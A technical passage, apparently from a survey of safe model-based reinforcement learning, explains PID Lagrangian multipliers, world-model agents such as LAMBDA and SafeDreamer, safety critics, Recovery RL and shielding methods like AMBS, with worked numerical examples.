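The plain multiplier adds up past violations, so it rises for as long as the cost is over the limit. It peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, when the policy needs no further correction, so the cost then drops well below the limit. The multiplier falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit. By then the multiplier is too low, and the cycle starts again.

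Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, which is known in engineering for oscillating when badly tuned. Their PID version adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × D).

Here I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. When K_P and K_D are zero, the formula gives the plain multiplier.

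The table applies both rules to the same series of costs. The limit is 25, the cost before the first update was 10, K_P and K_I are 0.01, and K_D is 0.02.

| Update | Cost | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The PID multiplier is already positive at the first update, before any violation, because the cost is rising quickly. It peaks when the cost does and falls as the policy improves. The plain multiplier is still at its highest at update 5, when the cost has returned to the limit. In practice the two rules would produce different costs, since the policy would respond to the higher multiplier at update 2.

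In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped the oscillations and the derivative term prevented overshoot. A larger K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. A high λ also makes the policy's updates so large that learning becomes unstable, which they prevented by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, for example, reward gets a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9.

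Later results are mixed on how much PID helps. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of tasks with camera images, a plain Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a standard model-free method) fluctuated around the limit, while the PID version met it consistently. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID and a plain Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. On one driving task, the mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID and 64 without. These experiments all used model-free agents, so they are only indirect evidence about policies that learn in imagination.

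The augmented Lagrangian probably gives some of the same benefit, because its squared term also makes the penalty weight respond to the current violation. Stooke and colleagues show that such a term adds the same kind of damping as their proportional term, but also has a second effect that can counteract the damping.

### LAMBDA

LAMBDA learns from 64-by-64-pixel images taken from the robot's point of view. A single image doesn't show what is behind the robot, so the world model needs a memory. It is a recurrent state space model, the design used in PlaNet and the first Dreamer agent. It computes each latent state from the previous one, the last action and the new image. The cost model is a classifier that labels latent states safe or unsafe. As unsafe examples become rarer during training, LAMBDA gives them more weight.

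A policy trained in a learned model can get good scores by exploiting the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts a gap between two pillars, the policy will learn to drive through it. Yarden As and colleagues therefore treat the model's parameters as uncertain and maintain an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over the parameter values that fit the data. They track the average and spread of a single network's parameters during training, then sample new parameters from that distribution. This takes less computation and memory than training an ensemble of networks.

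For each update, LAMBDA samples five models and runs the same policy in all of them from the same starting states, for 15 steps. Critics add the long-run reward and cost. The agent then uses the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates:

maximise max_i J_r(π, p_i) subject to max_i J_c(π, p_i) ≤ d,

where p_1 to p_5 are the sampled models. Suppose they predict rewards of 8, 9, 11, 9 and 10, and costs of 10, 20, 12, 31 and 18. LAMBDA scores the policy as if it earned 11 at a cost of 31. With a limit of 25 it counts as unsafe, although its average predicted cost is only 18.2.

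Optimism about reward encourages the robot to explore where the models disagree about how much reward it can get, while pessimism about cost discourages it from exploring where any model predicts danger. The reward and cost estimates can come from different models. In the example, the third model predicts the reward of 11 and the fourth predicts the cost of 31. This approach encourages more exploration than the robust planner of Liu and colleagues, which also uses the worst predicted cost but averages the reward.

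The argument for this method depends on the true dynamics being among the plausible models. Five samples from an approximate posterior may all miss the same hazard, and then even the highest cost estimate is too low. In experiments by As and colleagues, LAMBDA was safer and earned more reward than a version that averaged the five models.

LAMBDA takes 12 million imagined steps for each episode of 1,000 real ones. Each update starts from 32 stored sequences of 50 states and runs 15 steps from each state in each of five models, which makes 120,000 imagined steps, and there are 100 updates after every episode. A million real steps with the simplest robot would take about half an hour in real time, while the computation takes about 18 hours on one graphics processor.

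LAMBDA updates its multiplier using imagined costs rather than costs recorded in real episodes, so the multiplier can't make up for a cost model that underestimates costs. Only retraining the cost model on new real data can correct this. The imagined cost estimate is also a discounted total, while the budget applies to the undiscounted total over an episode. With LAMBDA's cost discount of 0.995, a steady rate of cost gives a discounted total equal to the undiscounted cost of 200 decisions, whereas an episode contains 500. If an agent doesn't meet its constraint, As and colleagues recommend tuning this discount factor.

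### What SafeDreamer changed

Huang and colleagues built BSRP-Lag, a background-planning version of SafeDreamer, because their online planner was too slow for some real-time uses. Like LAMBDA, it trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts with an augmented Lagrangian and uses the imagined costs to update the multiplier. It differs from LAMBDA mainly in its world model and in how strictly it applies the cost limit.

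BSRP-Lag takes its world model from DreamerV3, while LAMBDA uses an earlier Dreamer design. BSRP-Lag's latent state has 48 discrete variables with 48 possible values each, whereas LAMBDA's latent variables are continuous. BSRP-Lag also uses a single world model instead of sampling five as LAMBDA does, so it lacks LAMBDA's protection against confident but wrong predictions.

DreamerV3 includes techniques for handling quantities of very different sizes. Costs are hard to predict because they are usually zero and then arrive in bursts. The critics therefore learn a compressed value, sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into 0.7 and 1,000 into 6.9. They also predict a probability for each of a set of possible values instead of a single number. Huang and colleagues attribute some of LAMBDA's weaknesses to its lack of such techniques.

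BSRP-Lag applies the cost limit much more strictly than LAMBDA. LAMBDA averages the critic-based cost estimates over the 15 steps of a rollout, while BSRP-Lag adds them up, which makes the result 15 times as large. BSRP-Lag also sets the limit at 2 instead of 25, so a policy meets it only if the estimated long-run cost averages less than about 0.13 per imagined state. Huang and colleagues found that the sum brought the policy closer to zero cost than the average did. On some tasks, BSRP-Lag could train with a limit of zero, at which the online planner rejected every plan, but BSRP-Lag needed more data to converge.

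This strictness probably compensates for some error in the imagined costs. If the cost model predicts half the true cost, a policy that meets a limit of 2 in imagination may still have a real cost well below 25. The margin doesn't protect against a danger to which the model assigns no cost.

In Huang and colleagues' tests with camera images, BSRP-Lag reached rewards similar to LAMBDA's with a 94.3% lower safety cost. The two methods differ in many parts, so this comparison doesn't show how much each part contributed. Separate tests show that the world model's representation of the scene matters, because the safety cost failed to fall when the model was no longer trained to reconstruct its images.

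### Limiting trust in the model

In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021), the agent imagines shorter rollouts where its learned model is less reliable. It trains an ensemble of dynamics models, measures how much their predictions differ at each imagined step, and ends the rollout when the sum of these differences reaches a limit. For example, with a limit of 1, the agent imagines 20 steps in a familiar corridor where the predictions differ by 0.05 per step, but only 4 steps in a new corridor where they differ by 0.25.

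The agent also mixes real data into its training batches when the models disagree too much on average. If the average disagreement is 0.4 and the limit is 0.3, at least a quarter of the data must be real. Suitable limits are hard to guess, so Zanger and colleagues choose an initial rollout length and share of real data, measure the disagreement these produce, and use the results as limits from then on.

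A mathematical bound on a new policy's cost motivates the design. It starts from the true cost of the current policy and uses the model only to predict how much the new policy would change it. If the current cost is 20 and the model predicts a change of +3, the estimate for the new policy is 23, plus an allowance for error. That allowance shrinks to zero as the new policy approaches the current one, however bad the model is. If the model halved every cost, only the predicted change would be wrong, whereas LAMBDA's entire estimate would be halved. The practical algorithm replaces the worst-case errors in the bound with averages, which gives up the strict guarantee.

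On simulated walking robots, the variable rollouts worked better than fixed schedules that lengthened rollouts during training. Under those schedules, the critics' estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The benefit of adjusting the share of real data was less clear. In a task with walls that could fall over, the agent accumulated a cost of 18,000 before reaching a safe policy with a set level of reward, while the best model-free method accumulated 385,000. Zanger and colleagues gave the agent the cost function, so it had to learn only the dynamics and rewards. Early trials on Safety Gym went badly, which they attributed to sensors that show only part of the scene and to strong correlations between state variables.

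Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, moved much of an agent's early training into a learned model because they were concerned about the many random actions agents take at that stage. Their agent, MBPPO-Lag, combines PPO and a Lagrange multiplier with an ensemble of eight dynamics networks. PPO needs only records of a policy's actions and their outcomes, so it can learn from trajectories generated by the model much as it would from real ones. Huang and colleagues used MBPPO-Lag for tasks with sensor readings but not for tasks with images.

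Safe SLAC, which Hogewind and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes less use of its model. It learns a latent representation of camera images and trains a policy on that representation with a Lagrange multiplier. Huang and colleagues classify it as planning neither online nor in the background. The latent model helps the agent interpret images, but the policy doesn't train on imagined rollouts.

### How large must a penalty be?

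In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) train an agent, SMBPO, that aims for no violations. They use a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier, and calculate how large it must be to make every unsafe action worse than every safe one. An engineer specifies which states count as violations.

Training a safe policy is difficult because failure can already be unavoidable in a state that is still safe. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time has not hit anyone yet, but it will whatever the driver does. Thomas and colleagues call such states irrecoverable and assume that failure always follows within some number of steps, H.

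Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and suppose that after a violation the agent receives −C at every step for ever. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the penalties begin, for a discounted total of

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure for ever, so it is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is always better if

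C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it takes up to 100, and 151 if it takes up to 500. C must grow because a longer delay gives the agent more time to collect reward and discounts the penalty more heavily.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that no fixed penalty can reliably produce a policy that uses exactly its cost budget. A penalty only has to be large enough to forbid failure, whereas a positive budget requires balancing reward against cost. But the proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the agent can find the best policy. Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random dynamics, in which an action is safe if the agent can keep the probability of failure below p, and an unsafe action must lead to failure within H steps with probability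 at least q. Their formula for C then requires qγ^H to be greater than p. But they also note that q can't exceed p, so this condition can't be met and the formula gives no valid penalty.

For learned dynamics, the theory uses the worst prediction from a set of models that must include the true dynamics. SMBPO instead averages over its ensemble's predictions, because Thomas and colleagues found that using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. It simulates 10 steps ahead and recalculates C from observed rewards. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it matched or exceeded the reward of model-free safe methods with far fewer violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

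### Searching at every step or training in advance

A trained policy chooses an action with one pass through a network, whereas SafeDreamer's online planner predicts 45,000 steps per decision, in six rounds of 500 sequences. Because the planner repeats each action four times, it makes 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode and predicts about 11 million steps in total. LAMBDA predicts a similar number, 12 million per episode, but it does so between episodes and only during training. Thomas and colleagues reject MPC partly because it may run too slowly to control a robot in real time.

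Another advantage of online planning is that the planner can use an improved cost model at its next decision, whereas a policy needs more training before its behaviour changes.

Both approaches usually imagine about 15 steps, but either can use critics to estimate what happens beyond that horizon. As and colleagues replaced LAMBDA's policy with the planner of Liu and colleagues, keeping the same world model, and the agent performed considerably worse. When no goal was in view, the planner failed to find one, while the trained policy had learned to turn on the spot until a goal appeared, which brings reward only later. The planner had no critics, so the result may mostly show the value of estimating what happens after the horizon, and it isn't a clean comparison of online and background planning.

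SafeDreamer allows a closer comparison, since its planners and its policy share a world-model design and all have a reward critic. When the robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, the online planner OSRP earned more reward than the trained policy, BSRP-Lag. BSRP-Lag did better in the box-pushing task, where the planners had trouble finding the wedging technique. Huang and colleagues suggest that online planning copes better with moving obstacles because it predicts their motion again at every decision, and that background planning suits static scenes that require precise movements. The explanation for the button task is incomplete, because the trained policy also receives an updated latent state at every decision. With only one task of each kind, the difference could also come from something other than the moving obstacles.

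## What does a learned safety critic add?

An agent that plans about 15 steps ahead can fail to predict a collision that is already unavoidable. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, and a wall appears 30 metres ahead. Even with full braking, the car hits the wall after two seconds, which is 20 steps if each step lasts 0.1 seconds. A 15-step plan with full braking ends before the collision, so its predicted cost is 0 even if the cost model is perfect. A safety critic addresses this by estimating all the cost still to come, including cost beyond the planning horizon.

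### Accumulated cost and probability of failure

The most common kind of critic predicts accumulated cost. Q_C(s, a) is the expected discounted cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation,

Q_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × E[Q_C(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action and E is the average over both. The cost to come is the cost now plus the discounted cost to come from the next state. V_C(s) is the average of Q_C over the actions the policy might take. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the difference Q_C − V_C the cost advantage. If it is positive, the action costs more than the policy's usual choice in that state, and training should make it less likely.

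The other kind predicts the probability of failure. Let I(s) be 1 if the agent has failed in state s and 0 otherwise. Then

Q_fail(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q_fail(s′, a′)].

The factor 1 − I(s) ends the count at the first failure, so the value never exceeds 1. Without discounting, this value is the probability that the agent ever fails. An agent with an episode budget needs the first kind of critic, but the second is enough if the designer mainly wants a walking robot not to fall.

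To train either critic, the agent takes a recorded step, computes the right-hand side of the equation with the current critic, and moves the critic's estimate towards the result. This is called bootstrapping, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. A crash first raises the estimate for the state just before it, then for the state before that, and so on.

A world model can speed this up by predicting the costs of several steps before the critic takes over. SafeDreamer's planner combines such estimates from rollouts of different lengths, using a method called TD(λ). *PIGDreamer* (2025) uses the same method to train its reward and cost critics. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives the formula, in which the estimate with n model steps has a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(n−1) and the longest, with H steps, has a weight of λ^(H−1). At λ = 0.95 and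 H = 15, the full rollout has 49% of the weight and the one-step estimate has 5%. The error of the combined estimate is the average of the separate errors, with the same weights.

Suppose the model is exact, γ is 0.99, and the critic is 10 too low everywhere. A one-step target is then 9.9 too low and the mixture 9.0. This difference compounds each time the critic is refitted to its targets, so after ten rounds the error is 9.0 with one-step targets and 3.4 with the mixture. If the model's predictions are wrong over those 15 steps, the critic learns the model's errors instead.

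### How discounting shortens the warning

At a discount γ of 0.99, a cost of 1 that is 50 steps away counts as 0.99^50, or 0.605. At a discount of 0.7, the same cost only 10 steps away counts as 0.028. An agent that rejects actions whose discounted cost is above a threshold ε will react to a failure that is certain to happen k steps away only if γ^k is larger than ε. The table uses a threshold of 0.1.

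| Discount | Certain failure 10 steps away | Certain failure 50 steps away | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.00000002 | 6 steps |
| 0.85 | 0.197 | 0.0003 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.605 | 229 steps |

The car covers its 40-metre stopping distance in 20 steps, so it needs a warning at least 20 steps before impact. With a discount factor of 0.7, the warning comes when the wall is 12 metres away.

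Designers still choose low discounts, because a high one can make every state seem dangerous. Suppose an untrained policy has a 1% chance of falling at each step, wherever it is. At a discount of 0.99, its failure estimate is about 0.5 in every state, and a threshold of 0.1 rejects every action. At 0.7, the estimate is 0.02, and only imminent danger raises it much. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) saw this effect in *Recovery RL* when they mapped their critic's estimates on simple navigation tasks. Higher discounts made the estimates rise earlier near obstacles, but the highest gave high estimates over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. They chose discounts from 0.5 to 0.85 and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. By the formula above, those settings give between 2 and 8 steps of warning of a certain failure, which may be enough for a slow robot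 arm.

A threshold on a discounted failure probability also allows the actual probability of failure to be higher than the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.7, a robot with a 4% chance of falling at every step has an estimate of 0.085. This is below a threshold of 0.1, but the robot would almost certainly fall within a 500-step episode. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a compensation factor to the discounted equation when it estimates the probability of reaching a goal safely.

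*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) replaces the discounted critic with one that predicts whether a walking robot will stay up over a fixed number of coming steps. The critic learns from yes-or-no labels taken from recorded rollouts, so a fall at the end of the horizon counts as much as a fall on the next step. The method also requires the critic's predictions to be consistent from one step to the next, and it combines several critics pessimistically. In simulation, a four-legged robot had fewer catastrophic failures under noise, pushes and changes of terrain, and its reward remained competitive.

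### Three designs from 2020

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) proposed that an agent should learn about danger where failure is tolerable, then apply that knowledge to a harder task. In its method, SQRL, the agent first pre-trains on an easy version of the task, learning a policy and a failure critic together. It deliberately tries actions just under the risk threshold, because these show most clearly where the boundary lies. During fine-tuning on the real task, the agent samples several actions, discards those the critic rates above the threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. SQRL also uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to propose safer actions.

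With SQRL, a simulated four-legged robot pre-trained at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5% of cases while learning to run at 0.4. An ordinary agent without a critic fell about three times as often. On a task where the agent could cross a narrow bridge between lava pits or walk around them, the fall rate was 1%. The agent walked around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2, so the threshold controlled how much risk it took. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the agent without a critic did the task better.

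Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during fine-tuning stays under the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent later encounters. A robot that learns to run faster than it ever has will probably violate the second assumption. Srinivasan and colleagues identify unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for future work.

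Recent evidence supports pre-training the critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a critic to rate options, which are courses of action lasting several steps. On a large map with a military zone and a school to avoid, an agent with a pre-trained critic had almost no violations. An agent that learned the critic during the task still had 87% and 83% fewer violations than the two comparison methods that reliably solved the task.

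Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, dropped the separate pre-training phase and deliberately made the critic overestimate risk. Their training objective raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions already in the data. An action unlike any the agent has tried therefore gets a high estimate until experience lowers it. The agent resamples its action up to 100 times to find one with estimated risk below the threshold, and each updated policy must stay close to the previous one.

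Across five simulated tasks with robot arms, vehicles and a walking robot, this method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Some of the other methods also got failures close to zero, but later in training. Weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the deliberate push gave nearly the same performance, so the resampling and the small policy updates may account for much of the benefit.

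Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update, but the bound is weak in practice. To keep failures under the limit in the worst case, the critic must overestimate the cost advantage by more than 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ), where δ limits the size of a policy update. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 28, which is impossible because the cost advantage is a difference between two probabilities. In the experiments, agents failed quite a few times even when the permitted failure probability was 0, because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

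In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues separated the two goals that the other designs combine. A task policy pursues reward alone, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates the proposed action as too risky. Before the task starts, the agent learns from recordings of violations, which the researchers made by steering the robot into obstacles or adding noise near fragile objects. When the recovery policy steps in, the agent stores the result under the action the task policy proposed. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded because it couldn't learn that its risky proposals didn't advance the task.

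The recovery policy comes in two versions. The model-free version is a network trained to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version plans with a learned dynamics model, using the cross-entropy method to find the sequence of 5 to 15 actions with the lowest sum of critic estimates. Both worked well in navigation, but the model-based version did much better when a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling others. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors, which is plausible, since a sum over several predicted states depends less on any single estimate.

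Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times higher on a surgical robot. More successes also raise this ratio, so these figures don't measure the reduction in violations alone. Most of the rival methods, including SQRL, used the same pre-trained critic, so the advantage comes mainly from how Recovery RL uses it.

The team also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the block task with model-based recovery, it was in control for 98% of violations, so the critic had flagged the danger, though perhaps too late. The figure was 27% when a second arm moved through the workspace. It was zero on the surgical robot, which worked from camera images and used model-free recovery, so the critic there had not detected the danger before any of the violations.

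### What a model-based agent borrows

SQRL and the conservative critic are model-free, and so is the task policy in Recovery RL. A model-based agent can use the same kind of critic at the end of a plan. Latyshev and colleagues estimate the cost of an H-step plan as

c_0 + γc_1 + … + γ^(H−1) c_(H−1) + γ^H × Q_C(s_H, a_H),

with the costs c_0 to c_(H−1) from the cost model and Q_C from the critic. For the car that can no longer stop, a short plan has predicted costs of 0 throughout, and the last term supplies the whole warning. Recovery RL's planner goes further and uses critic estimates at every step, with no separate cost model.

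The world model also gives the critic more data to learn from. Huang and colleagues update SafeDreamer's cost critic on imagined rollouts of the current policy, whereas a model-free agent has to run its latest policy in the environment to find out what it does. However, if the cost model misses a hazard, the critic can't learn about it from imagined rollouts.

### Why critics underestimate danger

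A safety critic has few failures to learn from, and a good critic makes failures even rarer. In Recovery RL's block task, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps violated a constraint, even though the researchers had provoked violations. The agent still did well with 1,000 recorded steps, but its performance fell sharply with fewer than that.

The correct risk estimate also changes whenever the policy does. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all past data will overestimate risk, because early policies followed careful actions with reckless ones. They therefore trained it mainly on recent trajectories. Underestimating risk is probably more dangerous, and a critic will do this if the policy becomes less cautious than the one that generated the critic's training data.

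Minimising cost also biases the critic's estimates downwards. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each as 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but if the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times out of four and averages 9. Bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier states. If the same kind of choice recurs at each of ten steps, with independent errors and a discount of 0.99, the estimate at the start is about 9.5 too low.

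In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' cost estimates in two model-free methods, CPO and the PID Lagrangian, with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across environments. High-reward actions that broke the constraint could therefore appear safe, which Gao and colleagues consider a key cause of violations during training.

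Many designers train several critics and use the highest estimate, so that one low estimate can't make an action look safe. Recovery RL uses two critics this way, and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four. *COP-Q* (2026) describes two other recent methods with the same aim. CAL learns costs conservatively, and ORAC combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Latyshev and colleagues instead average the estimates from their cost critics, but take the highest estimate from their immediate cost models.

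### The price of overestimating risk

Overestimating risk reduces reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that stricter limits reduced failures but slowed the agent's learning of its task. They also point out that if the overestimate were large enough, no action would pass the test and the robot would stop acting. To prevent this, after 100 failed attempts their agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, even though that action failed the test. Srinivasan and colleagues had a similar problem early in training, when their critic rejected most safe actions. They worked around it by computing the critic's targets from the unrestricted policy, which departs from their theory.

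Overestimates of danger are also harder to correct than underestimates. When an agent underestimates a danger, it runs into it and records the cost, but it avoids actions whose danger it overestimates, so it may never collect the data that would show them to be safe.

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, therefore raises the critic's estimate only near known unsafe states, by adding an extra cost to states that resemble recent unsafe ones stored in its memory. It increases the extra cost when the critic's estimates fall below the costs of sampled trajectories and reduces it when they are too high. On eight simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE had far fewer violations than the PID Lagrangian method at similar or better reward. When the team replaced the targeted cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and 5 led to more violations than 3. Unlike a constant, the targeted cost helps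 the agent distinguish which states to avoid, but MICE's memory holds only states where the agent has already been unsafe.

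## Can a shield or filter block unsafe actions?

A safety critic prevents accidents only if its predictions can change what the robot does. A shield, also called a safety filter, can replace the policy's action before the robot takes it. The task policy proposes an action, a check predicts where that action leads, and a backup policy takes over if the action fails the check. Recovery RL works this way, with its critic as the check. The task policy can be anything that outputs actions, even a person with a joystick, because safety is supposed to depend only on the check and the backup.

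### Shields computed from a known model

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in 2018. Their method requires an engineer to supply a safety rule and a simplified model of everything in the environment that affects the rule. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stop when the light is red". *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how a program turns the rule into an automaton that detects violations, combines the automaton with the model to form a game between the agent and the environment, and solves this game before training begins.

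Suppose a cart drives along a corridor towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most one, staying between 0 and 3, and then moves that many cells. The solver first removes every state in which all actions cause an immediate crash, such as a speed of 2 with no free cells ahead. Next it removes states in which every action either crashes or leads to a removed state. One of these is a speed of 3 with 2 free cells, because braking to 2 uses up both cells and leaves the cart in the state removed earlier. The solver repeats this step until there are no more states to remove, and the shield then allows only actions that lead to the remaining states. With 5 free cells, a cart at speed 3 may brake to 2 but may not keep its speed.

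Such a shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, even during training, and it guarantees minimal interference. Both guarantees assume that the model is accurate or conservative. With 6 free cells, the shield lets the cart keep a speed of 3, which leaves 3 cells, just enough to stop. If the brakes then fail once because the floor is wet, the cart will crash.

### Replacing the known model with a learned one

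Nobody can write down such a model for a robot that sees through a camera. One alternative, bounded prescience shielding, searches a simulator for a safe path. In the worst case it has to try every path, and an Atari game with 18 actions has about 1.9 million five-step paths. Latent shielding avoids this exhaustive search by running the agent's policy in a world model for 15 steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli developed latent shielding into approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), which uses DreamerV3 as its world model. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, AMBS does the following:

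1. Take the proposed action in the world model, starting from the current latent state.
2. Let the task policy choose the next actions, up to 15 steps ahead, and use a safety critic to extend the check to 30 steps.
3. Repeat this 512 times.
4. Execute the action if at least 99% of the rollouts are free of violations. Otherwise, let the backup policy act.

The aim is to keep the risk of a violation over the next 30 steps to at most 10%. The stricter test reserves 9 of those 10 percentage points for errors in the estimate, so at most 5 of the 512 rollouts may contain a violation. AMBS trains two critics and, unlike Recovery RL, uses the lower of their estimates, because Goodall and Belardinelli wanted to avoid needless interventions.

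The car travels 2 metres per step and needs 40 metres to stop. A 30-step check detects the wall at 60 metres, so the backup policy has ten steps before it must start braking.

AMBS needs a label on each recorded state showing whether it breaks the rule, and a backup policy. It trains the backup in the world model to minimise cost and ignore reward. An engineer who already has a safe policy can use that instead, as Wendl and colleagues do in their agent SOOPER. A learned backup may be no safer than the task policy early in training, and the guarantee for an overridden action holds only once the backup has converged.

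### What 100 safe rollouts show

Suppose 100 imagined rollouts contain no violation. If the risk of a violation in the model were 3% per rollout, this would happen with probability 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The 95% upper bound on the risk is therefore just under 3%. With 512 safe rollouts, the bound falls to about 0.6%.

These figures bound the risk in the model, not in the world. If the cost model's training data included no glass, the robot can drive through a glass door in all 100 rollouts without a predicted violation. More rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. AMBS is especially vulnerable to such errors because it uses the same world model to train its two policies and to check their actions. An error that steers the task policy towards the door can also make the check approve the action. Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures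 in systems whose parts share representations and data.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many rollouts are enough to estimate the risk to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) with the true dynamics,

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε² with a learned model.

For ε = 0.09 and 95% confidence, that is 228 rollouts with the true dynamics and 911 with a learned model. AMBS uses 512 rollouts, for which the second formula gives only about 75% confidence.

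The second formula also requires the model to be accurate. If the agent looks ahead n steps, the model's probability for any set of next states must be within ε/n of the true probability, from every state. With n = 30, the largest allowed error is 0.003. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much data would ensure this for small problems with a finite number of states. In a grid world with four moves and four possible next cells, the agent would have to try each move about 11 million times in every cell.

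They call the accuracy assumption quite strong and suggest that the model may only need to be accurate in the states that matter for safety. But a careful agent rarely visits those states, so it collects little data about them.

Even a correct check permits a lot of risk over a long episode. If the agent had a 10% chance of breaking the rule in each 30-step stretch, independently of the others, it would break the rule at least once in about 65% of 300-step episodes.

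### When the policy and the shield work against each other

On five Atari games, AMBS had fewer violations during training than plain DreamerV3, with a reduction of 97% in *Kung-Fu Master* but only 21% in the driving game *Enduro*. Its best scores matched or exceeded those of plain DreamerV3, except for a negligible drop in *Enduro*. An augmented Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 had more violations than AMBS in every game. Each result comes from a single training run.

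Safe play and high scores mostly go together in these games, but in Safety Gym the quickest route to the goal often crosses a hazard. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes a new problem that the shield caused there. The task policy steers towards the hazard, the backup policy brakes, and the task policy then steers towards it again. The robot never detours around the hazard, because the task policy is trained only to maximise reward. Reward varied widely between runs, and Goodall and Belardinelli suspect this conflict was the cause.

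They therefore subtracted a multiple of the predicted cost from the reward when training the task policy. Over five runs per task, AMBS with this penalty had 63% fewer violations than the augmented Lagrangian agent on the easier point-robot task, 43% fewer on the harder one and 60% fewer with the car. Its reward was 10%, 33% and 21% lower, respectively. The agent became unstable with this penalty when training continued for 10 million frames. It was more stable with either of two more complex penalties, which also reduce how much the policy learns from unsafe behaviour.

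The shield may work with any policy, but the combination earns good reward only if the policy also learns to avoid the actions the shield blocks. The relabelling in Recovery RL is meant to teach the policy to do this.

The rule in AMBS applies to one state at a time. *RECREG* (2026) applies recovery-based shielding to regular safety properties, which can also restrict the order of events, such as by letting an agent enter a clean room only after washing its wheels.

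### Keeping a way back to safety

AMBS checks what would happen if the task policy stayed in control. The predictive safety filter of Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger instead checks whether the robot could still reach safety after the proposed action. At every step, it solves

minimise ‖u_0 − u_task‖²

over plans u_0, u_1, …, u_(N−1) that satisfy the constraints at every step and end in a known safe set. Here u_task is the proposed action, and the safe set contains states in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The filter executes u_0, so it leaves a safe proposal unchanged and otherwise makes the smallest correction that preserves a way back.

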